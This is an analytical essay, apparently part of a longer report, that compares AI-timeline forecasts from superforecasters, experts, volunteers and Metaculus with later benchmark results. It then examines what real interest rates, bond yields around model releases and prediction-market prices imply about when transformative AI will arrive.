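The AI Impacts surveys cover only people who have published at one of a few conferences, so they show little about how much a date depends on who gives it. Forecasting panels are better suited to this because their organizers put the same questions to people with different backgrounds. Organizers usually compare experts, who know the subject, with superforecasters, who have shown that they can predict events in other fields. Most superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in at least one year of a tournament on world events run by a US intelligence research agency (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Other panels consist of volunteers who take part because AI interests them.

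Superforecasters developed their skills on questions where little usually changes, so they may expect too little of AI. Volunteers may expect too much, because people who already expect a lot of AI are more likely to volunteer.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 80 superforecasters and 89 experts for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022. Only some of the experts specialized in AI, while the others worked on nuclear war, pandemics or catastrophic risk in general. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed the questions in teams of superforecasters or teams of experts, and later in mixed teams. They could revise their forecasts as they went.

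The institute offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, and for written reasons that improved other people's forecasts. It couldn't wait until 2100 to award prizes, so for distant dates it used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will answer. This encourages careful thought, but it can't correct a bias that skilled forecasters share. Someone who privately expected AI much sooner than the others did would score worse by saying so.

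Participants forecast when the first "advanced AI" would appear. The term means a single system that can pass a two-hour Turing test against questioners trying to expose it, answer questions in many subjects, solve programming problems of the kind used in job interviews, and learn a difficult Atari game within 100 hours of play. The median superforecaster answered 2060, with a 90% range from 2035 to 2120, and the median expert answered 2046, with a range from 2029 to 2097. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports these dates alongside the participants' answers about more demanding events.

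| Event | Superforecasters | All experts |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI (median date) | 2060 | 2046 |
| The philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists, by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% |
| Cheap AI can fully replace human labor, or changes the world as much, by 2070 | 13% | 25% |
| World output grows more than 15% in one year, by 2070 | 3.8% | 16% |

The last two rows come from a survey after the tournament, without prizes or teamwork. They describe developments much closer to transformative AI than the first row does, and the superforecasters thought both unlikely within half a century. Quoting 2060 as the superforecasters' date for transformative AI therefore places it far earlier than they would have.

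It is unclear how firmly they held these views. In the same survey, superforecasters gave a median chance of 3% for 15% growth by 2100, lower than their 3.8% for 2070. Experts gave 10% for 2100 and 16% for 2070. Anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100, so if each person had been consistent, each group's median for 2100 would have been at least as high as its median for 2070.

Discussion didn't bring everyone closer to agreement either. Over the tournament, the standard deviation of the superforecasters' dates for advanced AI fell by 38%, while the AI specialists' rose by 35%, though only nine specialists answered. The superforecasters may have converged because they heard better arguments, but it may equally be because they were rewarded for guessing what other forecasters thought.

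### Thirty-eight questions with answers

By 2025 the institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, it reports how likely each group had considered the results that AI systems later achieved.

| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
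| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress, and the superforecasters were further off. On each item, the experts had given the actual result two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters had. If the items were independent, these ratios would multiply to about 65 to 1 in the experts' favor. But all four results had largely the same cause, the unexpectedly fast improvement of language models, so together they are much closer to one item's worth of evidence than to four.

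The same participants erred in the opposite direction about green technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines captured about 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts had expected 0.60 million.

The superforecasters expected less progress than the experts in both hydrogen and AI, so they were more accurate on hydrogen and less accurate on AI. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The tournament is therefore evidence that superforecasters tend to predict AI progress too late, but not that they are worse forecasters than the experts overall.

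Individual participants were no more accurate than two simple rules: assume that nothing changes, or extend the current trend. Many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and both rules work well for those. Taking the median of everyone's answers improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. That may have been enough to beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

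### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began a monthly survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Murphy and colleagues describe a panel of 339 experts, including highly cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy researchers. The institute puts the same questions to superforecasters and the general public. Its *Wave 2* (2025) includes answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

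In LEAP's eighth wave, conducted in April and May 2026, the median forecast for AGI was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, assuming AGI comes before 2100. On that assumption, the median expert gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

The superforecasters' date was 14 years later than the experts' in the 2022 tournament, but three years earlier in LEAP in 2026. LEAP's definition of AGI requires outperforming most professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, which is harder than passing the tournament's four tests. The superforecasters therefore gave an earlier date for a harder event in 2026 than in 2022. If the two groups of superforecasters are comparable, their views must have changed considerably.

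The two groups of experts gave similar dates, 2046 and 2050, but they were different kinds of experts. The tournament had recruited people who study catastrophic risks, and many who choose that field take powerful AI seriously. LEAP recruited more widely, including economists. Murphy and colleagues found few significant differences between LEAP's computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers. But LEAP chose all of these people for their prominence, while the tournament's experts were selected partly for their concern about catastrophe, and that may matter more than profession.

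Forecasts vary more within each group than between groups. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. The median respondent in each of the five groups expected annual American economic growth of 2.5%. The date a panel gives can therefore depend more on which individuals happen to join than on which group they belong to.

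The LEAP question closest to transformative AI uses the writer Nate Silver's scale, which ranks technologies by their effect on society. Level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity. Level 9 is a "technology of the millennium", and Murphy and colleagues give the Industrial Revolution as an example. In the eighth wave, experts gave AI a 35% chance of reaching level 9 or above by 2040, and superforecasters about 32%. Among people who had also answered nine months earlier, the superforecasters' average level rose by 0.39 and the experts' by 0.20. The superforecasters had started lower, so this closed about half of the gap.

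### A vote share reported as a probability

The institute often has to ask LEAP panelists about things that nobody can measure objectively, such as whether AI progress has been "rapid". To make these questions scorable, it asks them to predict what panelists will think later. In the first wave, it described slow, moderate and rapid progress up to 2030 and asked what percentage of the panel would choose each description as the best match. The average expert's answer for "rapid" was 23%, which the institute reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

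Critics objected that a share of votes is not a probability. Someone who is certain that progress will fall halfway between two descriptions, and that the panel will split evenly, would answer 50% without being uncertain about anything. Even if each answer is an average over possible futures, it mixes two quantities:

expected share = P × a + (1 − P) × b

Suppose experts expect 23% of panelists to call progress rapid. If 80% of panelists would call it rapid when it is, and 10% would even when it isn't, the implied chance of rapid progress is about 19%. If those shares are 60% and 5%, the chance is about 33%. The original wording could therefore have made experts seem either more or less confident of rapid progress than they were.

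The Forecasting Research Institute accepted the point. It now reports that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid description, and it also corrected its announcement. Comments under the institute's *Introducing LEAP* record the change and credit a detailed analysis by the forum user titotal.

The AGI question doesn't have this fault, because it asks for the probability that more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. But that makes 2050 the median date for agreement, which could come years after AGI does if some panelists keep finding tasks that AI does badly. 2050 is therefore biased late as an estimate of when the technology itself will arrive.

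### LEAP's short-run record

When the eighth wave opened on April 20, 2026, the best 80% time horizon on METR's software tasks was 1.5 hours. Experts expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos, which was already close to the panel's year-end forecasts.

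Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours between late April and December is one doubling every seven months. This is METR's long-run rate, and the panelists may simply have extended it. The recent pace of one doubling every four months would have given about 6.4 hours.

Their longer-term answers imply a sharp slowdown. The median expert gave an even chance that the horizon would reach eight hours by 2030. Going from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours at the end of 2030 takes 1.2 doublings in 48 months, or one every 39 months. The superforecasters' median of 2028 implies one about every 20 months. The gap is too large to explain by the fact that medians from two separate questions needn't fit together exactly. Either the panelists had reasons to expect the trend to weaken soon, or they thought of eight hours as distant without working out how near it was.

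Similar misses occurred on other tests:

- **Programming.** Late in 2025 the median expert expected AI to score 14% on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out beneath the post that there were only 15 problems, so the model had solved five.
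- **Mathematics.** The median expert in 2025 expected AI to score 75% by 2030 on the main tiers of FrontierMath, and only 23% of experts expected 90% or more. The best score was 94% by September 2026.
- **Forecasting.** The panel also dated the point at which AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test of prediction. Superforecasters chose 2028, experts 2030 and the public 2033. By July 2026 the two had probably drawn level, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

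The forecasting result is the most contested. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* points out that many who gave early dates thought the test favored AI, because it includes many questions about weather, sports and finance, where access to data matters more than judgment. After the July result, Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, replied in *Not So Fast* that it had not found language models equal to superforecasters in its own client work. By November, though, Alexander (2026) reported in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that specialized AI systems equaled or beat the best humans on ForecastBench and in the Metaculus Cup, a separate competition.

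The institute also asked for the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems by 2040. The median expert answered 60%, while a quarter gave more than 81% and another quarter less than 30%. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, about a year after the experts were asked. If the annual chance is constant, 60% by 2040 works out to about 6% a year, so a solution that soon would be surprising but not absurd.

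### Volunteers who expected AI soon

The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, recruited 421 forecasters for its 2025 survey, mainly through its newsletter and posts on X. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and 90% by 2040. Nearly three-quarters had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. If self-selection makes forecasts too early, the effect should be easy to see in this group. Epoch AI compared the group's median forecasts for the end of 2025 with what actually happened.

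| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = human expert) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

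Of the volunteers' five forecasts of AI's abilities, two were nearly right, two were too low and one, for SWE-bench, was too high. SWE-bench scores were already fairly high, and some volunteers had argued that companies trained models specifically for it and that tests saturate quickly once scores start to climb. Volunteers who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted higher scores than the rest but were about as accurate.

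The volunteers had some help from recent results. Just before the survey, OpenAI announced o3, a model that raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 24%, and the organizers added such results to the survey a few weeks after it opened. But LEAP panelists had also seen o3, and their forecasts for FrontierMath were much less accurate. Todd, who joined LEAP in August 2025, predicted a score of 32% for the end of 2026, which was higher than most panelists' predictions. The volunteers had predicted 40% for the end of 2025, and AI reached that score by then.

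The revenue forecast was too low partly because the survey gave OpenAI's revenue for August 2024 instead of December. The correct starting total for the companies was about $6.4 billion. Tripling that in a year, at the high end of the growth rates respondents mentioned, would have given $19.2 billion. That is still more than a third too low, because the companies' combined revenue grew almost fivefold.

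They overestimated public concern about AI, the only subject on which they made the error one might expect from enthusiasts. Some thought that job losses and worries about safety would make AI a leading political issue within the year. They may have assumed that other people would soon find AI as important as they did.

### Metaculus and Samotsvety

Metaculus is a website where anyone can forecast, for points rather than money. When the XPT closed in October 2022, its users gave a median date of 2028 for a weak form of AGI and 2040 for a strong one. Hadshar places the tournament's "advanced AI" between the two in difficulty, so a comparable Metaculus date would have fallen in the 2030s, well before the experts' 2046 and the superforecasters' 2060. Some tournament teams cited an optimistic bias on Metaculus as a reason for giving later dates.

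Differences in skill alone don't explain the gap between Metaculus and the superforecasters. In January 2023, Samotsvety, a small group of forecasters with an exceptional competition record, gave AGI a 31% chance by 2030 and 63% by 2050. The tournament's superforecasters put the chance of Bostrom affirming that AGI exists at 1% by 2030 and 20.5% by 2050. The two groups' forecasts for 2100 were close, at 81% and 75%. Samotsvety defined AGI as an AI that could pass a Turing test against a very capable person, which may be an easier standard, and ChatGPT came out between the two forecasts. But a thirtyfold difference for 2030 is hard to attribute to those two things alone. Among forecasters of proven ability, those interested in AI seem to expect AGI much earlier.

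Metaculus's median forecast for AGI was about 50 years away in 2020 and later fell to 2031, according to the Longterm Wiki, an AI-written reference site. If both figures refer to comparable questions, the median moved nearly four decades earlier in a few years. This suggests that the 2020 forecast was much too late, assuming that the newer one is better. The 2031 date could still be wrong, because a crowd that has repeatedly been too slow can also overcorrect.

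### Todd's scores, including his own

Todd's October 2026 review compares forecasts by superforecasters, experts, the public and Todd himself, using many of LEAP's questions. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and experts underestimated it somewhat less.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd: 32%; most others: lower | 94% by September 2026 |
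| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Most: 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | About 3 hours by spring 2026 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most: 4% | 5.7% |

Todd gives two explanations for his own errors. In early 2025 he was unsure whether the faster trend would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also gave too little weight to further acceleration.

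His other mistake was to measure progress in percentage points. Test scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve, on which equal progress multiplies the odds of success, s ÷ (1 − s) for a score of s, by a similar amount. A rise from 2% to 4% roughly doubles the odds. The same progress from 10% leads to nearly 20%, but a forecaster who thinks in percentage points will expect 12%. This makes forecasts too low while scores are climbing from a low base. It makes them too high near the top of the curve, because the last few points take as much progress as many points did in the middle.

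The revenue forecast missed by much less than the volunteers' had, and Todd may have overshot on a similar question by predicting $225 billion for the leading companies. The figure for AI-assisted work also reflects less badly on the panelists than it seems to. Murphy and colleagues note that LEAP showed respondents a baseline of 2% for 2024, which later data raised to 4.1%. Panelists who expected 4% by the end of 2025 were therefore predicting that use would double. If 5.7% comes from the same data series, use grew by only about 40%, so they overestimated growth even though their number was too low.

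Todd compared the forecasts for December with results in October 2026, when he could already see that a forecast was too low but not that one was too high. His score therefore misses some of the forecasts that will prove too optimistic, which biases the comparison somewhat towards underestimates. The FrontierMath miss is far too large for this to matter, and scores on that test had nearly reached even Todd's 2030 forecast of 97% more than three years early.

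### Caution and enthusiasm

Most geopolitical forecasting questions are about whether something dramatic, such as a coup or an invasion, will happen within a few months. Usually it doesn't, so a forecaster who starts from the status quo and departs from it reluctantly will do well. In AI, the status quo is rapid improvement, so forecasters will greatly underestimate progress if they expect test scores to stay at today's level. If they instead expect today's growth rate to continue, they will underestimate progress only if it speeds up.

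The tournament's superforecasters seem to have leaned toward expecting slower progress. The arguments that teams recorded for later dates included that recent progress shouldn't be given too much weight against the longer record, that Ray Kurzweil and others had predicted advanced AI too early, and that current trends might not last. These are sensible points, and similar doubts would have improved the forecasts for hydrogen. In AI, they led superforecasters to give the actual results less than half the probability that experts did.

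By 2026 the difference between superforecasters and experts is less clear. Superforecasters gave earlier dates than experts for AGI, for eight-hour software tasks and for AI beating superforecasters at forecasting on ForecastBench. Only the ForecastBench date has already been tested, and it still looks too late. Experts share these errors, so a habit learned in geopolitics can't fully explain them. Both groups appear to expect fast progress to slow down soon; for example, their forecasts imply doubling times of 20 and 39 months. Unless progress does slow, 2047 and 2050 are probably too late for AGI as LEAP defines it.

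The panels' dates may be less late for transformative AI. Karger and colleagues asked how the American economy would change if AI surpassed people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Experts expected annual growth of around 4%, which is high but not unprecedented. If they are right, AGI could arrive years before the economy changes as much as in the Industrial Revolution. Apart from revenue, the panels have no comparable record of errors on economic questions, and most forecasters were right about GDP and employment.

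The short-run record doesn't show that enthusiasts predict AI capabilities too early. The volunteers were more accurate about FrontierMath than most of LEAP's panel, and they underestimated the companies' growth like everyone else. People interested in AI are probably better informed about it as well as more hopeful. Those who read a newsletter about AI progress had seen the steep part of the trend and took it seriously, so their capability forecasts deserve more weight than their self-selection suggests. But four years is a much longer extrapolation than one. About half of the volunteers expected machines to do every task, including physical ones, by 2030, and no result from 2025 tests that forecast.

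Enthusiasts are weaker at predicting how society will respond. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds the same pattern in *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. Its technical predictions mostly held up, but its political, geopolitical and cultural ones mostly didn't. Transformative AI depends on businesses, voters and governments as well as machines, so an enthusiast could be right about the technology and still give too early a date. The 2025 survey is only weak evidence of this, because it had just one question on public concern and many respondents probably picked a round number.

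## Market prices: interest rates and prediction markets

Economists have looked for a market price that depends on when investors expect transformative AI, because an investor who acts on a wrong date can lose a lot of money, while a panelist who gives one loses little. In January 2023 Chow, Halperin and Mazlish proposed the long-term real interest rate, which is the interest rate minus expected inflation. They argued that investors who expected transformative AI soon would demand much higher rates, whether they thought it would make everyone rich or kill everyone.

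Governments sell inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with consumer prices. The yield on such a bond is the yearly return to someone who buys it today and holds it until it is repaid, and it measures the real interest rate fairly directly.

Chow and colleagues considered share prices a worse guide than interest rates. Shares become worthless if AI kills everyone, so fear of that outcome lowers their price, while hope that AI goes well raises it. Even if AI goes well, the profits may go to a private company, and higher interest rates reduce what future profits are worth today.

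### Why growth and extinction both raise rates

The argument uses a standard formula called the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + δ + γg

Here r is the real interest rate and ρ is impatience, the extra return people want just for waiting a year. Chow and colleagues include the yearly risk of human extinction, δ, in ρ. Consumption grows at the yearly rate g, and γ measures how much people dislike having less to spend in some years than in others. People who expect to be much richer later, or to die before then, have little reason to save now, so borrowers must offer more interest to attract savings.

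With ρ at 1% and γ at 1, the formula gives:

| Expectation | ρ | δ | γg | Real interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% growth, no extinction risk | 1% | 0% | 2% | 3% |
| 10% growth, no extinction risk | 1% | 0% | 10% | 11% |
| 2% growth, 8% yearly extinction risk | 1% | 8% | 2% | 11% |

A long bond's yield reflects average expected growth over the bond's lifetime. If growth is 2% for 20 years and then 10%, it averages 4.7% over 30 years, and the 30-year rate should be about 5.7%. A ten-year bond would be unaffected.

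Investors are uncertain about the date, so a simple approximation is more useful. Suppose there is a chance P that money will be nearly worthless to a bond's owner by the time it is repaid in T years, because of either extinction or extreme abundance. The owner will then pay only 1 − P times as much for the bond, which raises its yield by

extra yield = −ln(1 − P) ÷ T

Under the simple approximation, a 50% chance of transformative AI within 30 years adds 2.3 percentage points to the interest rate. Chow and colleagues used a fuller model in which transformative AI brings either extinction or 30% yearly growth. In that model, the probabilities from Cotra's 2022 update, which imply a 63% chance of transformative AI by 2052, raise the 30-year rate by 3.1 points, compared with 3.3 under the approximation.

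### What they inferred, and where rates are now

At the end of 2022 the American 30-year real interest rate was 1.6%. Chow and colleagues' model gave 2.8% with no prospect of transformative AI and 5.9% with Cotra's probabilities of its arrival. A 50% chance of arrival within ten years would have added 6.5 percentage points to the rate, and a 50% chance within five years would have added 13. Real rates in their data had never passed 5%. They concluded that investors were firmly rejecting arrival within ten years and did not think it especially likely within 30 to 50, the alternative being that investors were badly wrong.

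*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) provides decent evidence that growth and interest rates are linked, but only for ordinary growth. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher yields on inflation-linked bonds came before faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. The paper also compares real rates with professional growth forecasts in a sample of up to 89 countries. When expected growth rose by one percentage point, real rates rose by about half a point on average. If that holds for AI, 10% growth would raise rates by about four points instead of the eight in the table. Changes in expected growth explained at most a tenth of the changes in rates.

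Nobody has measured how saving responds to the risk that everyone will die, so the evidence on extinction comes from studies of how people react to changes in their own life expectancy. People in Malawi saved more after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives, and people who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

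The ten-year real yield rose from 1.6% at the end of 2022 to 2.91% on December 2, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026). If expectations of AI caused the entire increase of 1.3 points, the approximation implies a chance of about 12% that extinction or extreme abundance will arrive within ten years. The 30-year real rate was 2.75% in March 2026, which Halperin described in Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026) as the highest in 20 to 25 years but within historical norms.

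Halperin also said it would be hard to tell from interest rates whether investors expected 5% growth. This matters because AI could transform society without 30% growth. Karger and colleagues' experts expected 4% growth from very capable AI. If growth rose from 2% to 4% ten years from now, the 30-year rate should be 1.3 points higher if γ is 1, or 0.7 points higher if γ is 0.5. Other influences can easily hide a change of that size. EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026) reports that the ten-year real yield rose from 2.63% to 2.92% in ten days in November. Low rates are therefore evidence against an economic explosion soon, but much weaker evidence against transformative AI in the broader sense.

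### Bond yields around model releases

If Chow and colleagues are right, yields should rise when investors learn that AI is progressing faster than they thought. Andrews and Farboodi tested this with US government bonds in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025). The 2025 version covered 15 AI model release dates, according to MIT Sloan. A July 2026 revision covers 30 between November 2022 and December 2025, for models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. They measured how yields changed from 30 trading days before each release to 30 trading days after it. They repeated the calculation with 5,000 sets of random dates to see how often changes as large would occur by chance.

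Yields fell by an average of more than a tenth of a percentage point for some bonds and stayed lower for about six weeks. Over a shorter window of 15 trading days on each side, changes this large would happen by chance about 4% of the time, after allowing for the number of bonds tested. Over the longer window, they would happen by chance 13% of the time, so the result is suggestive but not overwhelming.

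Andrews and Farboodi also sorted the releases by whether the median date for AGI on Metaculus moved earlier (17 releases) or later (13). The drop in yields was concentrated around the 17 releases that looked like good news for AI progress. The Ramsey rule implies the opposite if good news means faster growth.

Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) answered its title's question "No". On this reading, each release made investors less hopeful about growth or less worried about extinction. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that an average release would have lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or the yearly chance of extinction or extreme abundance by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, the second figure adds up to 2.9 points. Since a probability can't fall below zero, investors would have had to start with a yearly chance of at least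 2.9% in late 2022. The 30-year real interest rate was only 1.6% at the time, which makes this reading hard to believe. The estimate has also shrunk with more data, from 0.21 points in an earlier draft titled *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025).

There are several other explanations:

- **Rich savers.** If the gains from AI go mostly to wealthy people, who save a larger share of their income, there will be more money looking for safe investments. That pushes yields down.
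- **Safer government debt.** Kung, Lustig and Paron argue in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (2026) that faster growth would help the government repay its debts, so investors accept a lower yield. But the price of insurance against an American default barely moved around the releases.
- **Who controls the models.** Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, found that yields fell around releases of models that companies keep to themselves and rose around models that anyone can download. Investors may care who will profit as well as how fast AI improves.

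Andrews and Farboodi say they cannot distinguish between such explanations with their data. They do think the reaction shows that investors take transformative AI seriously. But the reaction cannot be used to estimate when transformative AI will arrive, because nobody can interpret its sign.

### Models in which AI lowers rates

Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, has built models with opposite implications. In Maresca (2025), *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, a household's wealth when transformative AI arrives determines how much of the automated labor it controls. Households therefore compete to build wealth beforehand, which raises one-year interest rates to 10–16%, compared with about 3% without the competition.

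Maresca's 2026 paper has the opposite result. Growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). In this scenario, AI shifts wealth toward people who own risky assets such as shares. The people whose saving sets the price of safe bonds may gain little, or see their wages fall, so they want to save more even as the economy grows quickly. According to Blockworks, Maresca wrote that the two papers "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities".

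Chow and colleagues anticipated part of this objection, arguing that asset prices roughly reflect investors' wishes in proportion to their wealth. If a small elite expects to become extremely rich, its reluctance to save should therefore have the most influence on prices. This argument works if the elite trades safe bonds. If the elite mainly holds shares, and worried workers and their pension funds hold the bonds, Maresca's result seems more plausible.

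They also listed exceptions. Rates need not rise if people care only about how their consumption compares with other people's, or if AI creates so many new goods that extra money stays as useful as before. Uncertainty also weakens the effect. If there is a 50% chance that growth rises to 10% in 20 years, with ρ at 1% and γ at 1, a simple average of the two outcomes would put the 30-year rate at 4.3%. The correct figure is 4.1%, because a bond's repayment is worth most if growth stays slow. The gap is larger with a bigger boom.

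In all these cases, rates could be low even if many people believed transformative AI was near. Anyone who inferred from low rates that it was far off would then forecast too late a date.

### Why traders may not correct the price

Chow and colleagues estimated that investors who knew interest rates should be three percentage points higher could make about $1 trillion from US government bonds alone. If that opportunity existed, someone would presumably have taken it.

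One obstacle to betting on transformative AI is that a trader may have to wait years for interest rates to rise. A fund of long inflation-linked bonds loses about 20% of its value when rates rise by one point, so a trader who bets against it gains about 60% from a three-point rise. If there is a 10% chance each year that other investors will come to expect transformative AI and push rates up that much, the bet earns 6% a year on average. But an ordinary one-point fall in rates costs the trader 20%, and the 30-year real rate moved by two points in 2022. A fund manager who is right about AI could still lose money years before it arrives, and clients could leave as a result.

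The 30-year real rate rose from 1.6% when the argument appeared to 2.75% by March 2026, which implies a gain of over a fifth, before interest and fees, for someone who made this bet at the start. Halperin attributes the rise mainly to the fight against inflation, so the bet may have succeeded for a reason unrelated to AI.

Another obstacle is that a trader who expects extinction, or so much abundance that money hardly matters, gains nothing by being paid afterward. The bet pays only if other investors change their minds before then. Chow and colleagues point out that borrowing avoids this problem. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance of extinction next year can borrow $10 without interest and expect to repay only $5, whatever other investors think. But few people can borrow large sums for 30 years at anything near the government's rate, so such borrowing can't move prices much unless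 many wealthy people hold the same view.

Investors may also never have thought carefully about transformative AI. Chow and colleagues cite examples of how much markets can reveal, such as the 461% rise in lithium producers' shares after the announcement of American hydrogen bomb tests in 1954. The economist Armen Alchian worked out from share prices that lithium was the secret material. But some people already knew that secret, so prices could reflect their knowledge, whereas nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive. Still, it seems unlikely that investors are ignoring transformative AI completely by now, given how yields react to new models.

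### Other reasons for high rates

Reading the recent rise in rates as a sign of AI risks the opposite error. In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) studied the natural rate, the real short-term rate that would prevail without temporary disturbances. Many estimates of it have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. They added up the changes in four estimates during three-day windows around several kinds of news. Around AI releases, the natural rate fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points. News about government budgets accounted for about 20% of the rise and news from the Federal Reserve for none of it, and they call the rest a puzzle.

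The contribution of public debt is disputed. Brooks (2026) argues in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* that investors want compensation for growing deficits, citing the fact that long yields hardly moved when AI shares fell sharply in early November. But MarketWatch's *The bond market now has an even bigger fear* (2026) reports that yields tumbled during a similar fall in October. On October 15 alone, the ten-year yield fell by 0.09 percentage points despite two reports of unexpectedly high inflation, as Yardeni (2026) notes in *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields*. Each episode has too many possible causes to settle the matter.

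Inflation mostly misleads people who look at ordinary bonds instead of inflation-linked ones. The ordinary ten-year yield was 5.07% on December 2, but 2.16 points of that was compensation for inflation. Yields on inflation-linked bonds, called real yields, exclude this compensation, and *Is It Real?* (Chinn 2026) shows that they account for most of the increase in ordinary yields during 2026. Inflation can still affect real yields, because they rise when investors expect the Federal Reserve to fight it with higher interest rates.

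Borrowing for data centers raises rates more directly. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued about $160 billion of dollar bonds in the first three quarters of 2026, a fifth as much as the US Treasury raised in long-term bonds. AMRO, an Asian economic research organization, studied 14 such issues since 2023. Real yields rose about 0.031 percentage points more on announcement days than on other days, according to Newsroom America's *AI Bond Boom Lifts US Treasury Yields, AMRO Analysis Finds* (2026). If all these rises had lasted, they would total 0.43 points, a third of the increase in the ten-year real yield since 2022.

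This borrowing reflects a few companies' optimism about AI, whereas the Ramsey rule concerns how much savers in general expect to consume. A forecaster who puts a rate raised by corporate borrowing into the formula will conclude that savers expect a boom sooner than they do, and will get a date that is too early.

### Prediction markets and locked-up money

On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens by a set date and nothing if it doesn't. A price of 20 cents looks like a 20% chance. Unlike on Metaculus, each trader has to pay up front and wait for any payout.

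Suppose a contract on transformative AI within two years costs 5 cents, and a trader is certain it won't happen. The trader can bet against it by paying 95 cents for a contract that returns $1 in two years. But 95 cents in two-year government bonds, which yielded 4.86% in early December, would grow to $1.045, so the bonds earn more than a bet that is sure to win. The bet becomes worthwhile only when the price of the transformative AI contract rises above 9 cents. Enthusiasts can therefore hold the price at 9 cents, even if the event is impossible, without giving anyone a financial reason to bet against them.

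Buyers also give up interest, which discourages them from correcting a price that is too low. If q is the true chance and R is what $1 in bonds grows to by the end date, no well-informed trader gains by trading as long as the price is between

q ÷ R and 1 − (1 − q) ÷ R

With the yields of early December, including 5.07% for ten years, this gives:

| True chance | Two-year contract | Ten-year contract |
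|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 to 9 cents | 0 to 39 cents |
| 5% | 5 to 14 cents | 3 to 42 cents |
| 50% | 45 to 55 cents | 30 to 70 cents |
| 95% | 86 to 95 cents | 58 to 97 cents |

The price of an unlikely event can be too high by much more than it can be too low, and the reverse is true for likely events. Near dates that most traders consider improbable will therefore tend to look too probable, which is an early bias. Later dates that they consider very likely will tend to look less likely than they are, which is a late bias. This cause doesn't consistently make a median date read from a series of contracts too early or too late, but over ten years the possible error is very large. An exchange can remove most of the problem by paying interest on the money it holds.

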